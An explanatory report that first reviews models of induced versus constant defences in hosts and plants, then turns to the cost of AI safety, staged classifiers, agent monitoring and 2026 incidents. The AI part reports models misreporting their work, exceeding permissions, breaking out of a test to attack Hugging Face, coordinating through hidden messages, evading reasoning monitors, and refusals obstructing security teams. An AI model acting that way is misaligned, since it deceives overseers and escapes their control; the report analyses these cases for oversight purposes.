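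The way the model penalises immune activity may exaggerate the fitness advantage. Hosts lose fitness for effectors that are active before an infection and at its end, but not for those they use in between, so a response that subsides in time carries almost no penalty. Hosts without the shared gene still seldom evolved such a response, which supports the explanation that the networks that produce it are hard to reach by small steps. The shared gene also created a weak point, because removing it disrupted the response more than removing other signalling proteins did.

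### Mites that suppress a tomato plant's defences

The red spider mite *Tetranychus evansi* blocks a tomato plant's defence signals with proteins in its saliva. The proteins act after the plant has accumulated its defence hormones, so the plant has apparently detected the mite. A related species, *T. urticae*, usually triggers the defences and suffers from them. These mites do about twice as well on plants that can't make or perceive jasmonate, one of the defence hormones.

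Suppression should therefore be worse for the plant, unless it saves resources that the plant can put into seeds. Liu, Legarrea and Kant (2017), in *Tomato Reproductive Success Is Equally Affected by Herbivores*, tested this on a dwarf tomato variety. They put five female *T. urticae* on each of 15 plants and five *T. evansi* on each of another 15, and left 15 uninfested. They ended the experiment after about 86 days, when the infested plants had produced no new fruit for three weeks.

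Uninfested plants had the most fruits, and plants with the suppressing mite had the fewest. But fruits from plants with the suppressing mite contained about 4.7 seeds each, compared with 2.5 on plants with *T. urticae* and 1.7 on uninfested plants. As a result, the number of viable seeds per plant did not differ detectably among the three groups.

Neither group of infested plants had detectably fewer seeds than the uninfested plants, so this result does not show that the two mites caused equal losses. The infested plants had produced ripe fruit earlier and then stopped, while the uninfested plants were still productive. Liu and colleagues expect the uninfested plants to produce more seeds over a lifetime, but including the seeds expected from their unripe fruits did not produce a detectable difference. With 15 plants in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate difference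 between the two mites' effects.

It also doesn't isolate the effect of suppression, because *T. evansi* multiplies faster than *T. urticae*. In earlier work under similar conditions, it exhausted its plants about a week sooner. Plants that can't respond to jasmonate would help separate the cost of defence from the damage caused by a larger mite population, but they produce too few seeds for this test.

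Liu and colleagues still expect suppression to be worse for the plant outdoors, where animals may spread its seeds less widely if it has fewer fruits. Suppression also has disadvantages for *T. evansi*. A competing mite, *T. urticae*, produces more offspring when the two species share a plant, and predatory mites eat more spider mites from suppressed plants than from plants with active defences.

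Sometimes the defender weakens its own response. When hornworms, which tolerate nicotine, feed on wild tobacco, the plant limits its nicotine and releases more of the odours that attract the hornworms' parasites. Earlier research that Liu and colleagues cite found that this increases the plant's fitness.

### Defences that are hidden or keep changing

As Harvell argued, switching a defence on only when needed may also slow the attacker's adaptation, because the defence is hidden most of the time. Gardner and Agrawal (2002), in *Induced plant defence and the evolution of counter-defences in herbivores*, modelled this for herbivores that can evolve resistance through one gene of large effect or many of small effect. In their model, defences switched on only when needed could keep herbivore numbers down for over 50 generations longer than always-on ones, and plants produced much less of the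 defence in the long run. However, the model does not include herbivores evolving to avoid triggering the defence.

*Defended Fortresses or Moving Targets* (Adler and Karban, 1994) compares a plant that stays the same with one that increases its defences when attacked and with a "moving target" that changes at random when eaten. Change itself can help the plant because different herbivores often do well on different plants. For instance, damaged squash leaves become more resistant to one beetle and more vulnerable to another.

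In the main simulations, a plant has two states. Herbivore 1 eats plants in state 1 at a rate of 1 and plants in state 2 at a rate of 0.5, and herbivore 2 does the reverse. The plant that increases its defences follows a rule designed for herbivore 1, so it switches to state 2 when damaged. If herbivore 2 caused the damage, switching doubles the loss from 0.5 to 1. The plant then stays in state 2, because its rule treats a loss of 1 in that state as a sign of a herbivore 1 outbreak twice the usual size.

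The moving target changes state at a rate proportional to the damage it suffers. Damage is twice as high in the worse state, so the plant leaves that state twice as fast as the better one. During a long outbreak of one herbivore, it spends about two thirds of the time in the better state and loses 0.67 on average. A plant that never changes state loses 0.75 on average over outbreaks of the two herbivores. A plant that misidentifies herbivore 2 loses 1 throughout that herbivore's outbreak.

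Each type of plant did best under some conditions. The plant that increased its defences did best with a single herbivore and a defended state that reduced growth by 10%. The moving target did best with two equally common herbivores and no reduction in growth. With two herbivores and the 10% reduction, the plant that stayed permanently undefended did best. Changing had no advantage when the number of herbivores was constant.

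The herbivores in Adler and Karban's model don't evolve, so the model can't show that a changing defence is harder to adapt to. They distinguish the benefit they describe, which the plant gets during its own life, from any slowing of herbivore evolution. They suggest that herbivores could evolve to exploit a predictable response, and that a moving-target defence would resist this because it relies only on damage, which is hard to conceal. But *T. evansi* blocks the response that follows damage, so it doesn't need to conceal the damage.

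### Which assumptions decide between the models?

The models differ mainly in what the attacker can change:

| Model | What the attacker can change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kamiya and colleagues, specific receptor | Whether the receptor recognises it | More always-on defence where parasites are common |
| Kamiya and colleagues, specific effector | Whether the effector kills it | Little change in the balance |
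| *Immune signaling networks* | The host's signalling | Always-on defence |
| Martin and Tate | Which signalling protein it disrupts, and how | Mostly always-on defence, unless a shared gene suppresses the effector |
| Gardner and Agrawal | Its resistance to the defence | Switched-on defence stays effective for longer |
| Adler and Karban | Nothing | A changing defence wins if there are several herbivores and costs are low |

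When a defence switches on only after detecting an attacker, attackers may evolve both to survive its effectors and to escape its detector. They encounter the effectors less often than they would if the defence were always on, which slows the evolution of resistance, but they gain more by escaping the detector. Which effect matters more depends on whether attackers can more easily change what the detector recognises or survive the effectors. A receptor for something many parasites share, such as lipopolysaccharide, is probably harder to escape than one that recognises a particular strain.

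If a plant hides its defence and this slows the evolution of resistance in local insects, neighbours whose defences are always on benefit too. Natural selection will favour hiding for this reason only if enough of the benefit goes to the plant or its relatives, as it might in a long-lived tree that hosts many generations of the same insects. Being a moving target doesn't depend on this condition, because the plant itself suffers less damage.

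Variation among parasites can favour either always-on or switched-on defences. In the model by Hamilton and colleagues, it favours a mixture of the two, but that advantage depends on the host detecting each infection. The model by Kamiya and colleagues shows that switched-on defences become less useful when parasites vary in what the host's receptor has to recognise.

Whether a defence is always on or switched on by attack can also affect how easily it evolves to be more effective. Tiffin, Inouye and Underwood (2006), in *Induction and herbivore mobility affect the evolutionary escalation of plant defence*, calculated when a mutation that makes a plant's defence more effective will spread. If herbivores can leave a defended plant, the mutation spreads under a wider range of costs when the defence is switched on than when it is always on. If they can't leave, the always-on defence has the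 wider range when *α*(2 − *B*) > 1, where *α* is the share of the plant's life during which herbivores attack and *B* is the share of feeding that the defence prevents. A defence that halves feeding meets this condition only if herbivores attack for more than two thirds of the plant's life. The herbivores in this model can't evolve resistance, so it covers only the plant's evolution.

Nearly all of this is theory. Kniskern and Rausher searched published studies for the patterns of resistance and infection expected if enemies evolve to avoid detection while hosts evolve to detect them. They found support for this in plants but none in vertebrates or invertebrates. Their test is indirect, so it doesn't rule out such evolution in animals, but it doesn't support applying the receptor result to the insect immune systems that inspired Kamiya and colleagues' model.

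## What does safety cost an AI developer?

A developer can make an AI system safer by training it differently, checking its inputs and outputs, or delaying its release until it passes a test. The cost of these measures is called the alignment tax. The developer pays part of it, the standing cost, whether or not anyone misuses the system, and the rest only when a safeguard acts.

### Where the term comes from

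Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the term to a talk that the computer scientist Paul Christiano gave in San Francisco in August 2019. Christiano described the tax as any competence that someone gives up by insisting that their AI robustly try to do what they want. He credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

The idea of an alignment tax also included development time. EA Forum's *alignment tax* lists a 2017 article by Yudkowsky, *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the range of human abilities.) LessWrong's *alignment tax* counts developers' time, extra computation and lost performance. At one extreme it describes, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, the tax is as high as possible and aligning a system removes all its performance.

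Developers have run into four kinds of cost. Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks, which affects every answer it gives afterwards. Checking requests takes computation, which the developer pays for constantly if every request is checked. Wrongful refusals occur only when a safeguard acts, and release delays occur only when a test or an incident reveals a problem, although testing itself takes time before every release.

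### Does safety training make a model less capable?

Early results were fairly encouraging. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021 that larger models did not incur significant alignment taxes. In 2022 OpenAI reported that training GPT-3 on people's ratings of its answers, to produce InstructGPT, made it worse at some tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss, but not all, by mixing in the kind of ordinary text GPT-3 had first learned from.

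*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, who found losses in the same abilities and compared several ways to reduce the losses. Merging models by combining their parameters worked best, but a slight loss remained.

Researchers have since found much larger losses in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained each of three reasoning models, all built from Qwen-32B-instruct, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed piece of reasoning in one data set, DirectRefusal, and long reasoning in the other, SafeChain. They then tested the models on 1,000 new harmful questions and on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions that require PhD-level knowledge.

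| Model | Safety training | Correct answers on GPQA | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | None | 58.6% | 60.4% |
| s1.1 | DirectRefusal | 35.4% | 0.8% |
| s1.1 | SafeChain | 51.5% | 30.8% |
| DeepSeek | None | 55.6% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek | DirectRefusal | 40.4% | 6.3% |
| DeepSeek | SafeChain | 54.5% | 42.1% |
| LIMO | None | 49.5% | 29.5% |
| LIMO | DirectRefusal | 34.8% | 1.2% |
| LIMO | SafeChain | 41.4% | 30.5% |

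The base model got 40.4% on GPQA and gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful questions, so learning to reason had made all three models more capable and more harmful. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers, but it lowered every model's GPQA score to the base model's level or below.

The average score of s1.1 on GPQA and two mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% with DirectRefusal and to 56.3% with SafeChain. The ten-point loss with SafeChain on AIME24, one of the mathematics tests, amounts to only three of its 30 problems. The losses with DirectRefusal are too large and too consistent to be due to chance.

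Safety training can also weaken a model's reasoning without making it safer. After training on SafeChain, LIMO lost eight points on GPQA and gave slightly more harmful answers. The DeepSeek model lost only one point with the same data, but its share of harmful answers fell by less than nine points. Huang and colleagues suggest its GPQA loss may have been small because SafeChain's answers came from a related DeepSeek model.

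These figures probably overstate what a careful developer would lose. The researchers added safety training as a separate last step and included no reasoning problems, which might have preserved the model's reasoning ability. A model that learns from a thousand examples to think briefly and refuse may start to think briefly about mathematics too. The measure of safety is also crude. A model that refused every question would get a perfect score, and one of the researchers' examples of a harmful question is a request for a Spanish swear word.

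The training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight processors, so nearly all of the downside was the lost reasoning ability, which would affect every later user.

Other researchers have tried to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method that, during safety training, freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. It also cites a study that found a better balance between safety and reasoning when the safety examples contained shorter reasoning. That finding seems to conflict with the results for DirectRefusal, so reasoning length probably doesn't explain the losses by itself.

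*SAVeR²* (2026) proposes training in three stages. The model first learns to reason about safety, then the researchers select examples of moderate difficulty, and finally they reward answers that pass checks. The paper defines the tax as the fall in a model's reasoning score during safety training, so the tax is zero if the score stays the same or rises. The 2025 survey defines it as a loss that safety training inevitably causes. No experiment could find a tax of zero under that definition, so the *SAVeR²* definition is better for testing whether safety training can avoid reducing a model's reasoning ability.

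### What does it cost to check every request?

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and put separate checks around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. It uses two classifiers, which are language models trained to recognise forbidden content. One checks the user's request. The other checks the answer as Claude writes it and, after each word or part of a word, estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

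The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised the share of requests refused on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public service, by 0.38 percentage points. The refusals are a usage cost, while the extra computation is a standing cost because the classifiers check a request for a recipe as thoroughly as a question about nerve gas.

In return, the guarded system refused more than 95% of automated attempts to get round its safeguards, compared with 14% without the classifiers. In a much harder test, Anthropic invited 405 people to extract answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on the task, and nobody got all ten answers in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

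However, the participants attacked a system with earlier classifiers, which Anthropic had made by fine-tuning Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That system refused substantially more requests than the later one, whose classifiers Anthropic made from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best evidence of protection and the low refusal figure therefore come from different versions. The later version may be just as hard to bypass, but the automated tests are weaker evidence of this than thousands of hours of human attacks would be.

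Whether an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals is acceptable depends on how rare dangerous requests are. If one request in 100,000 were dangerous (an invented figure), ten million requests would include 100 dangerous ones. The classifiers would refuse 38,000 more requests than the model alone. If they worked as well as in the automated tests, they would stop 81 more of the dangerous requests, or one for about every 470 extra refusals. By the *C*/*H* rule, the extra refusals are worthwhile if stopping one dangerous request matters more than avoiding 470 refusals. That is much more plausible for a request about a chemical weapon than for one about a swear word.

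An average can also hide which users are affected most. If chemists sent 1% of all requests and received all the extra refusals, the classifiers would refuse 38% of what they asked. Anthropic has since developed classifiers that act in stages, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) presents as a more efficient defence.

Monitoring can also reduce customers' privacy continuously, because a developer may want to keep their data to look for misuse. According to TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic*, Anthropic arranged in September 2026 to monitor for misuse of its Fable models automatically on business customers' own cloud systems, without retaining their data. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi lists data retention as one of several possible reasons why Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly that summer.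 The others include unpopular models and a strong competitor, so we can't tell from this how many sales Anthropic lost because of data retention.

### Do refusals obstruct security teams?

People who defend computer networks often ask AI models for the same things attackers do, such as an explanation of how a piece of malicious software works. Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, calls the models' refusals of such requests a "safety penalty". After each refusal, an analyst has to do the work by hand, and the lost time may matter a great deal during an attack.

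Its main example comes from July 2026, when an OpenAI model broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had removed the model's usual safeguards for the test. According to Cisco Talos, Hugging Face asked its main cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), delayed the company's response.

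The example shows that refusals can harm a defender in an emergency, but not how often this happens or how long the delay lasted. Cisco Talos gives no refusal rate and advises organisations to measure their own. Cisco sells security products, so an independent count across many security teams would be better evidence than its account of one incident. The figure of 0.38 points can't be used to estimate defenders' refusal rate, because it describes the general public's requests and classifiers aimed at chemical weapons.

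Cisco Talos adds that attackers avoid the penalty by using open-weight models with few restrictions, and claims that these models have nearly caught up in reasoning. If so, refusals give little protection, but defenders can switch to the same models and only have to keep one ready. If open-weight models are still much weaker at attacking networks, refusals hinder both defenders and attackers more. The complaint is therefore strongest for small organisations that lack the staff or equipment to run a second model, and Cisco Talos believes that most organisations lack them.

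### The release that OpenAI cancelled

CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reports that in late September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because of the results of its internal tests. The model was finished and more capable than its predecessors, so this is an unusually clear case of a safeguard that imposes a cost only when it is triggered.

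Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used external tools and services when this might be unsafe.

Making an AI model safer can make it less useful, even if its release isn't delayed. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, describing a tradeoff between staying within scope and "avoiding laziness" when a task becomes difficult. An AI agent that gives up whenever it is denied access won't break in anywhere, but it will leave a lot of work unfinished. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models and more likely to exceed its permissions.

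OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). If GPT-6.1 would have come out in October, customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for a better model. They could still use GPT-6 Astra, so they lost only the improvement during that time.

The cost to OpenAI is harder to estimate. It paid to develop a model that it didn't sell, though some of that work presumably went into the successor. The week before it cancelled the release, it had also paused training of its most advanced models because agents had exceeded their instructions (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The effects of the two decisions overlap, so a fall in revenue would not show how much the cancelled release cost.

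Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. The company disclosed this in its S-1, the document that an American company files before it sells shares to the public.

### Can safety be free, or even profitable?

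Some researchers expect safety to improve a system. In 2023, Kornai and colleagues described a "safety dividend", meaning that a more rational system would be both more capable and safer. Askell and colleagues' finding about larger models suggests only that the tax may disappear as models improve.

OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra*, which describes the model of that name as both the most intelligent and the most aligned in the world. The Hugging Face incident had prompted OpenAI to build a test of whether a model would go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so in 48% of cases without its production safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

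This shows that a new model can improve in both capability and safety. Safety training may still have made GPT-6 Astra less capable than it would otherwise have been, because nobody compared it with a version that had received none. The evidence for its safety also comes from a single test, designed by the company that sells the model. Within weeks, OpenAI had a still more capable model that was worse at staying within scope, so greater capability doesn't reliably make a model safer.

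Safety can plausibly pay for itself when it protects the user. A business that gives an agent access to its files will prefer one that does only what it was asked, and Bloomberg reports that OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 Astra partly on how closely it follows users' directions. Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and finances, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A developer therefore has commercial reasons to prevent failures that customers would notice.

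Those reasons are much weaker for safeguards that protect people other than the customer. A classifier that blocks instructions for making weapons makes answers more expensive for ordinary customers and blocks some of their harmless questions, while mostly benefiting people who may never use the system.

### What happens when only one developer pays?

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper warns that an alignment tax encourages people to use models that are unaligned but more capable. In a competitive market, a developer that adds a safeguard may lose customers to one that doesn't, besides bearing the cost of the safeguard.

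As an invented example, suppose two developers would each earn 100 if they had no safety problems. A safeguard costs 10 and prevents an expected loss of 15 from lawsuits and a damaged reputation. But it makes the system slower and less willing to do what users ask, so if only one developer adds it, sales worth 15 move to the other.

| | Rival has the safeguard | Rival has no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
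| Developer has the safeguard | 90 | 75 |
| Developer has no safeguard | 100 | 85 |

The developer earns 10 more by leaving the safeguard out, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both leave it out and earn 85 each, although they would earn 90 each if both included it.

Let *c* be the cost of the safeguard, *L* the developer's own loss that it prevents, and *s* the sales the developer loses to a rival that doesn't have the safeguard. If *L* > *c*, two developers are better off when both add the safeguard, but each has a reason to add it regardless of what the other does only if *L* > *c* + *s*. When *L* is between *c* and *c* + *s*, the safeguard pays for itself across the industry, but competition makes it a bad choice for each company.

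Christiano's two ways of dealing with the tax, as EA Forum summarises them, affect different parts of this condition. One is to reduce the tax through better technical methods, which lowers *c* and probably *s*. The other is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping them coordinate. If every developer keeps to an agreement, *s* disappears, because customers have no unsafeguarded rival to move to.

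Developers could still agree to leave out safeguards that would benefit the public, because *L* includes only the developer's own losses. Harm to the public counts only to the extent that it also causes losses for the company. If a safeguard costs 10, saves the developer 5 and saves everyone else 200, both developers would agree to leave it out. Only a law, liability for the harm or their own concern for the public would lead them to add it.

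Anthropic's S-1 filing suggests that the company takes the loss of sales seriously. In it, Anthropic warns that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to Hindustan Times. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic also warns that the rest of the industry may not adopt similar safety measures. Companies list almost anything that could go wrong in an S-1, so these warnings don't show how large the cost is. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the whole industry slows too.

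Developers sometimes bear the cost of safety when their competitors don't. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra while competing closely with Anthropic, although no agreement required it to. But a few weeks' delay may lose a company few sales, and releasing a model known to exceed its permissions could have been very costly to OpenAI soon after the Hugging Face incident. Anthropic's month-long pause is weaker evidence that a company will pay to protect others, because guarding a model against theft also protects the company's most valuable property.

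## Which AI safeguards switch on only when a risk signal appears, and how quickly have they done so?

Developers already start some of their costlier safeguards only after a risk signal. These safeguards have taken anywhere from a few words of text to more than six weeks to work.

### Suspicious requests

Anthropic's first classifiers examined every request equally closely, but the newer system that Cunningham and colleagues describe checks most requests only briefly. Its first stage is a probe, a simple formula that estimates from Claude's internal activity whether an exchange is harmful. Claude already produces this activity as it writes an answer, so the probe takes almost no extra computation. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, a language model that reads the request and the answer together. The system then combines the two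 scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea of staged checks to a 2001 method for detecting objects in images, in which a quick first check rejected most negative examples and left the heavier computation for doubtful ones. At OpenAI, a fast filter similarly checks whether a request concerns a dangerous topic, and a classifier that uses more computation then examines the requests that do.

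Cunningham and colleagues ran their system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from 1 December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the requests the probe sent it. The probe can be this sensitive because its false alarms use only a little computation and don't inconvenience the user. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from Anthropic, reports that the whole system adds about 1% to computation.

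The researchers also paid people to attack this system and three others. They counted a weakness as serious if an attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computation (previous generation = 100) | Requests refused | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier that reads request and answer together | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
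| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first, classifier second | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Not all of the large saving in computation comes from using two stages. The third system needed 5.4 times less computation than the second, but an updated classifier with more efficient software accounts for a threefold reduction by itself. Replacing the small first classifier with a probe then cut computation by a further factor of eight.

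The gain in security is less certain. If the probe system were no better than the third one, attackers would have found about 1.7 serious weaknesses on average in 198,000 attempts, and one or none about half the time. If it were no better than the previous generation, they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The results therefore suggest that the probe system saves computation without becoming easier to attack, but they don't establish that it is harder to attack than the other two-stage system.

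The paper reports a refusal rate of 0.05%, compared with 0.38% for the original classifiers. But the previous-generation version tested in the paper had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so the probe can't explain most of that fall. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did, so scientists probably receive a disproportionate share of the remaining false alarms.

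This system checks an answer while Claude is writing it, so the only delay is a very short one that comes from averaging the probe's score over recent words to avoid reacting to a single odd one. A harmful exchange that never raises the probe's score is a bigger problem, because the second classifier never examines it. Nobody found a way to get all eight answers from the probe system. Experts working outside the paid programme found general ways round the third system, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

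A service can pass a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it, so that a user whose request was harmless still gets an answer. This is called fallback, and it works only if the weaker model can't give much dangerous help. A developer can also apply stricter safeguards to particular users. For accounts it considers high-risk, OpenAI makes GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests about cyberattacks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

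### Agents that go beyond their instructions

An agent may work for hours and take many steps that each look harmless. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for such long tasks. When employees began to use it, it failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused their access, added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has reviewed it, and then restored limited access.

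To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. The test was favourable because OpenAI had used the same failures to design its improvements, and it doesn't show how the monitor would handle new kinds of misbehaviour.

OpenAI has since built a larger system for its most capable models. Like Anthropic's, it first checks the model's internal activity at every word or part of a word. It passes suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's written reasoning and tool use. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation it monitors, far more than Anthropic's 1%. The two systems monitor for different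 things, so the figures don't fairly compare their efficiency. They do show that a first stage that uses little computation keeps the total low only if it passes on few cases or the later stages also use little.

The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding concerning activity. If the activity probably breached a critical security boundary, staff should pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so the whole process could take an hour. Once someone gives the order to stop, OpenAI can halt the output of its research workloads within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Most of the delay therefore comes from alerting staff and assessing the alarm.

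Customers who use Astra get a similar monitor. If it pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If another company's software is running the task through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops instead. OpenAI warned before the launch that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It gave no rate for these false alarms.

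A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can also fail if the reasoning leaves out signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When researchers told it to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected. Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in ordinary tests, so it may try to evade its monitors less often. But the results suggest that the same monitor could miss more misbehaviour as models improve.

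### Test results that suggest a dangerous ability

A developer can also tie safeguards to a model's capabilities. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also reduce the risks during development, even if it plans no release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

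Early test results are rarely clear, so the developer has to decide how much evidence should trigger the safeguards. After a few days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that its model Astra was Critical, and it announced this the next day, 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused all internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent.

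OpenAI later decided, by 1 September, that Astra was Critical. If it had waited for that decision before adding the new controls, the model could have spent another 25 days in development without them. Acting on weaker evidence avoided this delay, but OpenAI would have faced the same interruptions even if Astra had turned out to be less capable.

Anthropic had made a similar choice in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 protections, the third of its AI safety levels, for Claude Opus 4. The company had not established that the model needed them, but could not rule it out.

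For Astra, the response lasted several weeks and came in parts:

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that didn't meet the new requirements |
| 18 August | Announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the largest run |
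| 1 September | Said it would release Astra soon but limit its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to both the attack on Hugging Face and the first results from Astra, so we can't treat the pause as a response to the test alone.

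OpenAI restricted access to the model's riskiest abilities so that it could release the rest. The restriction also affected people who defend networks. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards may mistake legitimate activity for misuse. OpenAI said it expected them to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and it planned to widen defenders' access through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

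The response came soon after the test result, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell how long Astra had the ability before the tests found it. There was at least one earlier hint. On 19 July, 19 days before the announcement, a different model from the same family regained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal services. This was weaker evidence than Astra's test results, because that model had received different later training and used material that other agents had left behind.

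A threshold that applies only at release can also miss danger from unreleased models. A research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release led the attack on Hugging Face, so safeguards required only before a release would not have stopped it.

Thresholds also depend on the developer doing what it promised when a model crosses one. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its response to the same test result now depends partly on how close its competitors are, even though their progress doesn't make its own model less dangerous.

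### Incidents

An incident is the clearest risk signal, but it comes last, when some harm may already have happened. Developers have taken anywhere from less than a day to more than six weeks to find out about an incident.

| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models breached outside organisations during evaluations | From April | By 30 July | Public disclosure on 30 July |
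| OpenAI's agents gained access to Medicare, the American public health insurance programme | 18 June | August | OpenAI told the government on 10 September |
| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day and the public on 21 July |
| An OpenAI research model gained limited internet access | 20 September | The same day | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models until 1 October |

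In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at least six weeks to learn of the access and, once it knew, another 10 to 40 days to tell the government. An organisation can't change a stolen password or check its records for a breach it doesn't know about, so slow disclosure can prolong the harm even after the developer has stopped its own agents.

The Hugging Face attack is documented in the most detail, in a technical report OpenAI published in August. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The models ran without their usual safeguards, and OpenAI relied on keeping them off the internet. Agents began leaving one another messages in a shared internal service. They later used it to reach the internet and look for the test's answers at Hugging Face.

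OpenAI had several warnings before it made the connection:

| Date in 2026 | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | None reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected unusual scanning in the research network | Staff traced it to the evaluation but advised that the evaluation need not stop |
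| 5 July | After the shared service failed, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff began to stop the evaluation about five and a half hours later |
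| 20 July | Stolen credentials in the agents' files matched those that Hugging Face had already replaced | OpenAI told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation |

The 27 June alert came two weeks before the attack, and staff correctly traced it to the evaluation. They had enough information to stop the agents and chose not to. In early July they found a much more serious breach and repaired the service, but agents reached the internet through the rebuilt version within a day after the evaluations resumed. A more sensitive detector would not have helped much unless it had also led to a stronger response.

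The response was weak partly because the warnings reached different people. The leaders responsible for handling incidents didn't know in early July how much the agents were communicating. Staff also had an innocent explanation for strange behaviour, since the evaluation asked models to exploit flaws and an attack could look like the test working properly.

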